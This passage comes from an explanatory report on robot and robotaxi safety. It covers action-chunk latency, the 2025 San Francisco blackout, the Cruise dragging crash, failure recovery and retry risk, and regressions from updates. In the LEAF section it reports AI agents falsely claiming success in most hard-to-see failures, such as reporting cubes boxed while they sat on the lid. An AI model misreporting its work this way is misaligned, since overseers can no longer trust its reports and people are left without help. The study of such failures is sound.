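4. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

The method also keeps the next few actions close to the old plan, but less strictly the further ahead they are. With $H$ actions in a chunk and $s$ of them carried out between requests, the pull towards the old plan on action $i$, counting from 0, is

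$$W_i=\begin{cases}1 & i<d\\[2pt] c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d\le i<H-s\\[2pt] 0 & i\ge H-s\end{cases}\qquad c_i=\frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}.$$

The last $s$ actions have a weight of 0 because the old chunk does not extend that far.

In tests on six real tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match and making a bed, adding 100 or 200 ms of delay did not slow the work of robots using Real-Time Chunking. Robots that waited for each chunk of actions slowed steadily as the delay grew. However, Real-Time Chunking needs extra computation, which raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 ms.

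Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, moved that work into training. They gave the model the first few correct actions of each chunk and scored it only on the rest. They varied the number of given actions at random from 0 to 10, so the model learned to continue a movement after delays of up to 200 ms. On a robot that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, this version worked about as well as the original, with an average delay of 108 ms instead of 135 ms. Its main drawback is that developers must choose the range of delays in advance.

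Both versions make the chunks fit together, but neither updates the camera picture that the next chunk is based on. If a child reaches for a cup just after the camera takes that picture, the robot can continue smoothly towards the child's hand.

### Predicting the robot and predicting a person

The robot's next few commands are already fixed, so software can estimate where the arm will be when a new chunk starts. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, give the model this future position instead of the current one. If each action is a small displacement, the estimate is

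$$\hat s_{t+d}=s_t+\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}a_{t+k},$$

where $s_t$ is the robot's present position and the $a$ terms are the remaining actions it will carry out during the delay. Tang and colleagues found that existing models make little use of the robot's position. They therefore trained the model on the same picture with several later positions, each with its own correct actions, so that it could not rely on the picture alone.

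VLASH still uses an old camera image. FutureRTC also predicts what the camera will see. A small network shifts parts of the model's internal representation of the image to match the arm's planned motion, then fills in whatever the arm has uncovered. This adds less than 4 ms.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the outdated picture or the outdated position matters more. In simulation, they could give the models the true later picture, the true later position, or both. The table shows success rates on LIBERO with a delay of 20 steps, using the better of two ways of joining the chunks.

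| Input updated | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| Position only | 67.6% | 15.6% |
| Picture only | 95.8% | 16.4% |
| Both | 96.6% | 77.6% |

For π0.5, nearly all the harm from delay came from the outdated image. SmolVLA did much worse when only the image or only the position was updated than when neither was, probably because the two no longer matched and it had not been trained on such mismatches. When FutureRTC's predictions replaced the true inputs, π0.5 succeeded in 88.5% of runs, compared with 74.5% for VLASH and 73.7% for Real-Time Chunking.

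In these tasks, the robot causes almost all the motion. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle where other agents move independently. The robot's commands largely determine where its arm will be in 200 ms, but not where a person will be. A model may learn to predict regular motion, such as the flight of a ball, but a person can change direction during the delay.

### The 2026 comparison

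Agouzoul compared four methods under the same conditions: Real-Time Chunking, its training-time version, VLASH and A2C2. A2C2 adds a small network that uses the latest camera image to correct the current action at every control step.

The first tests used ten fast-moving tasks in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator, with 2,048 runs per task and setting. With chunks of 16 actions and a delay of eight steps, A2C2 succeeded in more than 90% of runs, while switching chunks without correction succeeded in fewer than 40%. With chunks of 30 actions and long delays, Real-Time Chunking was barely better than no correction.

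The second set used SmolVLA on LIBERO's 40 tasks, with ten runs per task and delays from 0 to 20 steps. At 50 steps a second, 20 steps would be 0.4 seconds. The success rates below are approximate.

| Method | No delay | 20-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-Time Chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time version, trained for delays up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained for delays up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
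| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

A2C2 performed best at every delay of four steps or more. VLASH's result is probably too favourable, because in these tests it received the robot's true future position, which a real robot would have to estimate. Real-Time Chunking's lead when there was no delay to correct is odd, and may come from a setting that let it replan more often.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the setup. At a 20-step delay without correction, SmolVLA succeeded in 56% of Jiang and colleagues' runs but about 11% of Agouzoul's. One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues' robot started a new chunk every 25 steps, while Agouzoul's carried out up to 50 steps of each chunk. Agouzoul tested only fixed delays in simulation, whereas delays on a real network vary.

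### Smooth movement is not fast reaction

A robot can move smoothly and still react late. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, worked out how long a robot takes to respond to a sudden event. Let $L$ be the inference delay and $E$ the time the robot spends on each chunk before switching to the next. If the event is equally likely to happen at any moment, then

| | Shortest | Average | Longest |
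|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for each chunk | $L$ | $1.5L+0.5E$ | $2L+E$ |
| Carrying on meanwhile | $L$ | $L+0.5E$ | $L+E$ |

Carrying on therefore shortens the average reaction time by only half the inference delay. With $L=0.2$ and $E=0.5$ seconds, the average reaction time falls from 0.55 to 0.45 seconds and the longest from 0.9 to 0.7 seconds.

An arm that reacts sooner can still travel farther before it reacts. In the worst case, the robot that pauses takes 0.9 seconds to react but is still for 0.4 of them, so at 0.5 metres a second it moves 25 centimetres. The robot that keeps moving takes 0.7 seconds and covers 35 centimetres at the same speed. Pauses slow the work down, but they can make a robot safer near people.

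Taking pictures more often shortens a robot's worst-case reaction time more than moving during computation does. Tang and colleagues report worst-case reaction times of 546 ms for a robot that waits for each computation and 46 ms for VLASH, which keeps moving, on the same fast processor. But the waiting robot carried out 25 steps, or half a second of movement, between pictures, while VLASH took a new picture as soon as each computation finished. By Lu and colleagues' formula, a waiting robot that carried out only two steps between pictures would have a worst case of about 86 ms, though it would stop and start constantly.

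Tang and colleagues also tested π0.5 at ping-pong. It returned 11 of 20 serves with VLASH. It returned none when it waited for each chunk, switched chunks without correction, or used Real-Time Chunking, although that method is designed for smooth motion.

Lu and colleagues' method, FASTER, shortens the delay. π0.5 normally refines a whole chunk of actions over ten passes before the robot can start to move. FASTER finishes the first action in one pass and sends it immediately, while the model continues to refine the later ones. On a modest graphics card, this cut the average reaction time from 470 to 372 ms, which is still too slow to be the only protection for someone standing next to the arm.

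### When no answer comes

In some hierarchical designs, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and NVIDIA's GR00T, a large model plans at a low rate and a smaller, faster model controls the movement. The large model can run on a distant server. If its answer arrives late, this might only delay the next subtask, because the small model on the robot keeps the arm steady in the meantime. However, the fast model has to be small, which limits what it can handle alone.

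A robot that gets its action chunks from a server has little time to spare if the connection fails. A chunk of 50 actions at 50 steps a second lasts one second. If the robot asks for the next chunk halfway through, it has half a second of planned movement left, enough to cover a 273 ms delay but not a dropped connection. The software on the robot therefore needs to do several things without help:

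1. Record when each picture was taken, and reject any reply based on one that is too old.
2. Start to slow down if no usable reply has arrived by a set deadline, before the old chunk runs out.
3. Move to a safe state that suits the task, using local sensors.
4. After the connection returns, take a new picture and ask for a new plan instead of resuming the old one.

The third step is difficult because holding still is not always safe. An arm holding a plate can usually stop where it is, but an arm pressing on someone's hand needs to release it, and a two-legged robot may fall if its motors lose power.

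*FluxVLA Engine* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a software platform that flags missing or outdated sensor data before they reach the model and can cancel a planned movement. Its developers leave collision avoidance and limits on the motors' force to the robot's own controller and operating procedures. Running such protections on the robot makes sense, because a safety check on a remote server stops working if the connection fails.

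### The San Francisco blackout

Robotaxis can depend on remote people as well as remote computers. In remote assistance, a person gives advice or confirmation to a vehicle that otherwise drives itself. People take seconds or minutes to answer, so this works only if the vehicle can wait safely and enough people are available.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that they have made the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at about the same time that a backlog formed, and delays in answering some of them added to the congestion.

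Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that videos showed Waymo cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service a day later.

City officials described the consequences at a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and first responders moved at least two of them. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

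City dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The surge that delayed answers to the cars also delayed answers on this backup channel.

The 7,000 crossings and the 1,500 stalled cars are compatible, because a car could cross several dark signals and then stall at the next. If each stalled car stalled once, there was about one stall for every five crossings. This ratio is rough, because the two numbers come from different organisations and a "stall" could have lasted a minute or an hour. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic, or how many remote staff it has relative to the size of its fleet.

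### How a queue grows

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a fleet sends $\lambda=100$ requests a minute, and the staff can answer $\mu=80$. After $t$ minutes, the number waiting is

$$(\lambda-\mu)\,t=20\times 30=600$$

for $t=30$. A car that joins the queue at that point has 600 requests ahead of it, so it waits $600/80=7.5$ minutes. The staff are handling 80% of the demand, but the wait keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts.

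A small rise in demand can make the queue grow much faster. If staff can handle 80 requests a minute and receive 100, the queue grows by 20 a minute. If stopped cars then block other robotaxis, which also ask for help, and requests rise to 120 a minute, the queue grows twice as fast. The delay also outlasts the surge. Even if requests stay at 100 a minute for half an hour and then fall to 40, staff need another 15 minutes to clear the 600 requests still waiting.

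The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have added to the delays caused by the staff shortage. He also notes that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff may have to free particular cars first. If 5 of the 100 requests a minute are urgent, such as one from a car blocking an ambulance, staff can answer those almost at once, and the wait for the other cars after half an hour rises only from 7.5 to 8 minutes.

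### More staff or more authority

A company can prevent such a queue by keeping more staff available or by reducing the number of requests. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 40 people can handle 80 requests a minute, and 50 people can handle 100. Keeping the extra ten on duty for a rare blackout is expensive. People who answer many similar requests in a row may also check each one less carefully. A local surge is easier to cover if staff in other cities can help, but a wider disaster could overload them all.

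Reducing requests means letting the cars decide more on their own. In the example, if the cars settled a quarter of their questions themselves, requests would fall to 75 a minute and the queue would stop growing. Waymo chose this approach. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It planned to send all its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". At the March hearing, Waymo also described more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing urgent problems, but it did not say when it would increase its capacity.

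Giving cars more authority to act without confirmation may let through mistakes that the checks would have caught. Smith notes that Waymo's cars had recently failed to stop for school buses, so their judgement was not always reliable. A sensible division would let a car decide alone where it has a strong record and still require confirmation where a mistake could kill someone. But the car needs to recognise which situation it is in, and a dark intersection crowded with pedestrians may fit both descriptions.

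The safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout showed an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads. An earthquake could also cut the mobile network, in which case extra staff would not help.

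### Why stopping is not always safe

A car that can't continue is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, such as being parked at the roadside. Stopping in a live lane may protect the passenger from a risky crossing, but it can cause a rear-end crash or hold up an ambulance. Smith has argued that SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, should set a minimum standard for this condition. He thinks a car that pauses in traffic where a human driver would not may belong at level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, where the system must reach safety by itself.

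Stopping also becomes more dangerous when many vehicles do it together. Traffic can usually get around one stalled car, but 1,500 can close streets. Tests of one car at a time would miss this, because a single blackout sends the whole fleet's requests for help to the same few assistants.

Waymo's cars were able to pull over when the company told them to. A rule that made each car pull over on its own after a minute without an answer might have kept more lanes clear. It would not have helped a car already boxed in at an intersection, so cars would also need to check for a way out before entering one.

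## When does trying to recover make things worse?

Recovery is what a robot does after something has gone wrong, either to get back to its task or to reach a safe state. An arm that reaches again for a cup it missed is recovering, and so is a robotaxi that pulls over after a crash. The standard SAE J3016 calls the safe state a "minimal risk condition", which is slightly misleading. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the standard uses the term for any stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even though other options may carry less risk. The term also describes only where the robot ends up, and the robot can hurt someone on the way there.

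Recovery goes wrong in three main ways. The robot may misidentify what happened and respond to an accident that did not occur. The failure may have put the robot in a state that its policy was not trained on. Or the robot may repeat the failed action without new information and expose people to the same risk each time.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and Koopman reconstructed the sequence from Exponent's partly redacted report. Times below are measured from the robotaxi's first contact with her.

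| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph, in view of the robotaxi's camera |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would have avoided contact |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body resists the motion |
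| Within 5 s | Remote assistance staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 s | The software reacts to the wheel slip and starts to slow the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car moved because one subsystem wrongly classified the impact as a collision from the side and commanded the car to pull over. After a collision, this subsystem chose between pulling over and staying put, using details such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. The woman was low on the ground, where the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise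 robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the narrow sense. The recall report does not specify whether the collision subsystem was learned or hand-written, so the case is better evidence about automatic recovery than about trained models.

Although the car never recognized that someone was underneath it, it stopped because a wheel was turning at perhaps 20 mph while the car moved at less than 8. A mismatch like that shows that something is wrong whatever the cause. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. But the check took two seconds to act, and the car took another three to stop.

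Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems and updated the collision subsystem. It said that a car with the new software would have stayed where it was. The update did not address the late braking before the impact. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a month would have one every ten months to eight years, so ordinary test driving would probably not reveal the problem.

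Pulling over made some sense, since a stopped car blocks traffic, and Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis influenced the design. Staying put can also do harm, as it did when stalled cars delayed an ambulance in the 2025 blackout.

### A humanoid hanging from a crane

A video that spread online in July 2025 shows a humanoid robot thrashing in mid-air until it brings down the crane holding it. The robot belonged to REK, a robot-fighting company in San Francisco. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, reports that the falling equipment narrowly missed technicians and identifies the robot as a Unitree H1, which stands about 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms. Futurism thought it was a G1, another Unitree model.

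Cix Liv, who runs REK, blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". In a later interview summarised by Futurism, he similarly said that the robot could not rely on its usual means of staying stable.

This explanation is plausible, because a policy that learned to balance on a floor has learned that pushing down with a leg moves the body. In the air the push does nothing useful, and the policy may respond with more and larger corrections. But that mechanism is an inference, and the stated cause comes only from the operator. Unitree did not reply to Fox News's request for comment. Ngo notes that nobody had independently verified the video and that some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Liv had asked people to make it go viral so that he could pay for repairs.

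News reports often mention a similar video from May 2025, in which an H1 at a factory in China lashed out. TechSpot described the cause as unclear. Heise's *Malfunction* described a coding error as probable, but that is a guess. An engineer switched the robot off, and nobody was hurt. Liv's explanation applies only to his own robot.

If Liv is right, requiring sensors to show weight on the feet before the balance policy starts would have prevented the July incident.

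### After a failure, the scene is unfamiliar

Household robots get into unfamiliar states by knocking over a bowl or pushing a cup behind the kettle. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 such situations from simulated runs in which a policy had failed, then tested whether six policies could finish the task from there. The table shows the range of success rates across the policies and four groups of tasks.

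| What recovery requires | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the action | The gripper missed, and the object has not moved | 7.4–56.9% |
| Adapting the action | The object has shifted a little | 3.6–41.9% |
| Restoring the object first | A bowl has been knocked out of position | 4.2–35.2% |
| Clearing something else away | Another object now blocks the task | 0–12.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeds in 94.5% to 98.4% of ordinary runs on these groups of tasks, finished the task in 15.6% to 32.6% of the situations taken from failed runs. Part of that drop comes from selection, because the situations come only from runs that some policy had already failed. The more informative pattern across the rows is that policies can sometimes correct their next movement but rarely repair the scene.

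Liu and colleagues also compared success rates before and after each failure. Averaged over the policies, the rate fell from 15.0% to 6.7% in the group of tasks with the smallest drop, and from 26.2% to 0.3% in the group with the largest. They suggest that repeated failed attempts push the scene further from anything in the training data. The comparison can't show how much of the drop came from the retries and how much from the original mistake, but it fits the theory of compounding error. Shorter action chunks helped, presumably because the robot looked at the scene more often.

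*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested policies on the SO-101, a low-cost arm. π0.5 recovered from 30.8% of its intermediate failures, while a smaller policy called ACT recovered from only 2 of 31. When sorting objects by colour, ACT never succeeded and got stuck in a repetition loop in 19 runs. *VLCP* (2026) reports similar loops in another vision-language-action model, which kept grasping just behind the object. The system proposed in that paper, which rewrites its own control code as it runs, recovered in 27.3% of the runs that contained a failed grasp.

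### The cost of trying again

Whether repeating an action helps depends on why it failed the first time. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes slips from traps. A slip is a small error of execution, such as a missed grasp, and the same action may well work next time. A trap is a feature of the task that defeats the robot's approach however often it tries, such as a lock that opens only anticlockwise when the robot is turning the key clockwise.

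Suppose that each attempt has a probability $h$ of hurting someone or breaking something. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one such event in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-h)^n .$$

With $h=0.01$ and $n=30$, this is $1-0.99^{30}\approx 0.26$. A risk of 1% per attempt has become about 26%.

A robot that succeeds stops trying, which limits the risk from slips. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, does harm with probability $h$ and otherwise leads to another attempt, the chance that harm comes before success is

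$$\frac{h}{h+s}.$$

With $s=0.5$ and $h=0.01$, that is about 2%. For a trap, $s=0$, so unlimited attempts can end only in harm. A robot that cannot tell a trap from a slip will therefore take most of its risk on tasks it cannot complete.

Assuming that attempts are independent and equally risky can understate the risk when each attempt changes the scene. If every failed grasp pushes a glass closer to the edge of the table, and the risk rises from 1% on the first attempt to 10% on the tenth, the total risk over ten attempts is about 43%. At a constant 1%, it would be under 10%. The assumption can also overstate the risk. If a movement is harmless in 99 kitchens but hits a shelf every time in the hundredth, 30 attempts are no more likely to cause a collision than one, although they may do more damage in that kitchen.

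To measure how much retrying helps without memory of earlier failures, Xie and colleagues gave AI agents control of a simulated arm in 40 tasks built around traps, with up to three attempts at each. On the 34 tasks where the scene was reset between attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 45% of the time on the first attempt. Retries raised the success rate to 62% when made by a fresh agent with no memory of the failure, and to 86% when made by an agent that remembered it.

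Even with memory, the agents often misdiagnosed failures. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 missed the cause, about half the time they attributed the failure to a slip and adjusted speed, force or distance. Opus 5.5 could carry out the repair once it was told the hidden cause, which raised its recovery rate from 43% to 93%.

### Training robots to recover

Ordinary demonstrations contain few mistakes, so one remedy is to create them deliberately. In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) pushed a simulated arm off course or made it freeze, then searched for movements that would let it complete the task. They kept only the corrections that succeeded when replayed, which left about 131,000 examples, and used these to train a separate vision-language model. Every ten steps, this model takes over from the policy and checks for a failure. If it finds one, it moves the arm before returning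 control.

| Policy | Success alone | Success with FailSafe | Extra time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 78.7% | 82.7% | 3.9 s |
| OpenVLA | 14.7% | 37.3% | 9.1 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.7% | 98.7% | 3.8 s |

These averages cover 75 simulated runs per policy in which the arm picked up, pushed or stacked cubes, so the gain for π0-FAST amounts to three runs. The method corrects the arm's motion, often by nudging it when it is stuck. Lin and colleagues say it does not yet handle errors that involve the objects.

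Such errors have proved harder to remove through training. Liu and colleagues added 3,184 human demonstrations of recovery to the training data of two policies. Success rates in the failed situations rose by 0.1 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the policy and the group of tasks. On the hardest group, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate in ordinary runs also fell, from 94.5% to 91.6%.

*Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) describes a different approach that leaves the policy unchanged and gives it a picture of a suitable intermediate state to aim for. This may suit cases where the arm has only drifted off its path.

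### What a success rate leaves out

Lin and colleagues report success and time but no measure of harm, such as collisions, dropped objects or contact force. The recovery rate in *LIBERO-RECOVER* likewise measures only whether the robot finished the task. A new recovery method could therefore raise both the success rate and the number of injuries, and these scores would not show the injuries.

*LEAF* comes closer to measuring damage because it records when an agent undoes its own work, such as by knocking blocks out of place while closing a lid. In tasks with several logged steps, this happened in 36% of Opus 5.5's attempts and about half of GPT-6 Astra's. The agents tested restored everything they had undone in at most a third of the attempts where this happened. Once they had marked a step as done, they seldom checked it again.

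In two tasks where the failure was hard to see, agents also claimed success in 85% of failed attempts. In one case, Opus 5.5 had to put cubes in a box with a transparent lid. It detected that the gripper kept stopping early, attributed this to the gripper reaching the bottom of the box, and reported the cubes in place while they sat on the lid. A false report like this ends the attempts and so avoids a loop, but it also means that nobody comes to help.

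Most of *LEAF*'s tasks restarted from a clean scene after a failed attempt. In a home, someone would have to put everything back, and some damage, such as a broken glass, couldn't be undone. The first-attempt success rates (50.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 47.5% for Opus 5.5) are therefore a better guide to what these agents could do alone than their three-attempt rates (86.7% and 82.5%).

### Limits on retries

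The simplest protection is to limit the number of attempts. If each attempt carries a 1% risk, three carry a total risk of about 3%. The limit should depend on what the robot is holding. For example, it might be three attempts for a sponge but one for a knife.

Attempts are hard to count because a VLA outputs a stream of action chunks and does not mark where one attempt ends and the next begins. Software outside the policy can count how often the gripper closes without lifting anything, or set a time limit for each subtask. The count also has to carry over when the planner makes a new plan. Otherwise, a planner that reissues "pick up the cup" will reset it each time.

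A limit on retries still allows three identical failed attempts, so each retry should also differ meaningfully from the last. LEAF-Lite, a set of instructions by Xie and colleagues, requires this. After a failure, the agent must note the facts and change at least one physical choice, such as where it grasps the object. A small change of speed or force does not count. The agent must also test its assumptions with small, reversible movements and recheck completed steps. With GPT-6.1-Sol as the agent, success within three attempts rose from 75.0% to 90.0%, and the rate of false success claims fell from 22% to 14%.

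The robot also needs to check that its action changed the scene, for example by testing whether the cup rose with the gripper. This check is probably safer in a separate program with a fixed rule, because the agents so readily explained away warning signs. Cruise's wheel-slip check worked this way.

### Moving after contact, and asking for help

Recovery needs a stricter rule after contact with a person than after a missed grasp. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who might be underneath. The software should treat a person it loses track of just before an impact as possibly under the car. If it cannot locate everyone, the car should wait for remote staff.

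In the Cruise case, staff connected within five seconds, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before it moved. A rule requiring cars to wait for staff after a collision would cause little disruption, because collisions are rare. It would need an exception for a car stopped in immediate danger, such as on a railway crossing.

Robot arms need a similar rule. Developers have to decide in advance which actions the robot may take after unexpected contact, such as opening the gripper or reducing its force, and block anything else until a person approves it.

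Current recovery systems differ in how they respond to failures they can't handle. *Recova* (2026) describes a system that asks a person for help when no suitable recovery works, then uses the person's demonstration to train its recovery policy. In *ReCoVLA* (2026), a recovery policy runs only for types of failure seen in training, and otherwise the original policy continues. Continuing after an unrecognised failure is fine in an experiment, but near people such a failure is a reason to stop.

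Whoever takes over also has to know what the robot did after the failure. Cruise's remote staff saw and heard the crash, but Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at the company called the emergency services. A bystander called them. Two recorded clips the car sent showed the impact but not the dragging. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team rated it a minor collision. The first clear internal message that the car had moved with the woman underneath came more than six hours after the crash.

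## How can a software update make a robot less safe?

A company can correct a fault in all its robots with a software update, as Cruise did after the 2023 collision, but an update can also give them all a new fault. A regression is a loss of ability or safety caused by a new version, which mishandles a situation that the old version handled correctly. In a failed fix, the fault was already in the old version and remains in the new one. Going back to the old version therefore cures a regression but not a failed fix.

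### Why fixing one behaviour alters others

A trained policy uses the same parameters for many behaviours, so a change to one can affect the others.

Suppose a robot grips glasses too hard, and its developers retrain it on recordings of gentler grips. Each training step moves the parameters $\theta$ a little in the direction that reduces the loss on the new examples, $L_{\text{new}}$. With a step size of $\eta$, the loss on an old task changes by about

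$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta).$$

Each $\nabla L$ is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that show how fast that loss rises as the parameter increases. If the two lists point in broadly the same direction, practice with glasses also improves the old task. If they point in opposite directions, the old loss rises, and the robot may start to hold a full saucepan too loosely. When the new recordings contain no saucepans, the training procedure doesn't detect this problem, and thousands of further steps can make it worse. Researchers call the severe loss of an old skill catastrophic forgetting.

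### Experiments on forgetting

In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) retrained the VLA π0-FAST, which had succeeded in 59.8% of runs on ten simulated LIBERO tasks. They picked five tasks it did badly on, used a monitor to find the moments when it probably needed help, and recorded expert demonstrations from those moments to the end of the task. The table shows success rates after four kinds of retraining, with 500 runs for each.

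| Retraining | The five weak tasks | The other five | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recordings only | 0.4% | 56.4% | 28.4% |
| New recordings only, with much smaller steps | 34.4% | 91.2% | 62.8% |
| New recordings only, with a penalty for changing important parameters | 32.0% | 90.8% | 61.4% |
| New and old recordings together | 49.2% | 95.6% | 72.4% |

Training on the new recordings alone reduced the success rate to almost zero, even on the tasks it was supposed to improve. One likely reason is that these recordings begin partway through a task, so they contain few examples of how to start one.

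The penalty in the third row adds $\lambda\sum_j F_j(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j})^2$ to the training loss, where $\theta_{0,j}$ is the old value of parameter $j$, $F_j$ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Like smaller steps, the penalty prevented most of the forgetting but also much of the learning.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results, but only for training that includes old data. In its tests, π0 and GR00T N1.5 learned ten tasks one after another. When each round of training used only the newest task, success on earlier tasks fell by 56 to 76 percentage points on average. When the training also included about a fifth of the data from each earlier task, the change ranged from a fall of 8 points to a gain of 7.

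With only 2% of the old data, the two VLAs lost 10 to 20 points, while small policies trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. With 0.2%, every policy forgot nearly everything. A few steps of retraining could restore skills that the VLAs seemed to have lost, but this doesn't protect people near the robot before developers notice the loss and retrain it.

A company that adapts another developer's model may not have the old data. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) proposes averaging the model's parameters from before and after retraining. In simulated and real tests, the averaged policy kept its general abilities and handled variations of the new task better than the retrained policy did. *Actions as Language* (2025) proposes expressing movements in ordinary words and training a small added set of parameters while keeping the original ones frozen.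 This largely preserved the underlying model's abilities.

Those abilities can otherwise disappear when developers first turn a vision-language model into a robot policy. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training on robot data alone cut one model's score on POPE, a test of whether named objects are in a picture, from 88.87% to 0.04%. Random yes-or-no answers would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers and may still have been able to detect objects. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary question-and-answer data did not prevent the decline, so including old data doesn't always preserve abilities, at least ones this different from moving an arm.

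### How an average hides a loss

An update can raise a robot's average success rate and still make it fail in situations where people have learned to rely on it. Suppose the old version of a policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 test scenes and the new version in 930. The new version might succeed in the same 900 scenes plus 30 more, or it might succeed in 70 new scenes but fail in 40 that the old version handled.

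*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such losses "negative flips" and measures them as a share of all cases, here 4%. Later work often divides by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 40/900, or 4.4%:

$$\text{negative flip rate}=P(\text{new version wrong}\mid\text{old version right}).$$

Even this rate gives every failure the same weight. If the 70 gains are better-folded towels and the 40 losses are knives left near the edge of a table, the update has made the robot less safe. Developers therefore need to examine each loss and set separate limits for the dangerous ones.

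### When the model runs on someone else's server

Some robots send images and instructions to a general model that another company hosts. If that company replaces the model or changes its standing instructions, the robot's behaviour may change even though its own software and version number stay the same.

Even a small update can make a robot much less safe. In the RoboAbstention tests, a few added sentences made one planner abstain far more often, so deleting similar sentences could presumably remove that caution. A new planner may also word its subtasks differently, and many policies do worse when the wording changes.

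*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines this problem in language models rather than robots. A newer model from the same family may score better on average yet miss some questions its predecessor got right. The paper found no signal that reliably predicted which questions these would be across all the cases it examined. A robot maker therefore can't assume that a better general model will be better at its robot's tasks.

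The maker can ask the host to keep providing one version of the model, record which version answered each request, and repeat its own tests before switching to another. It can also program the robot not to operate with a version the maker has not approved. However, staying on one version means missing later safety improvements, and hosts eventually retire old versions. An intruder could also tamper with the model, but an ordinary update can change a robot's behaviour without any attack.

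### The Waymo school-bus case

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars also had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These two aims can conflict when a car has stopped close to a bus, because the car must stay still while the bus is signaling but may also need to move out of its way.

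Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how an update exposed this conflict. The feature for priority vehicles already existed, but a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus was still showing its stop signals.

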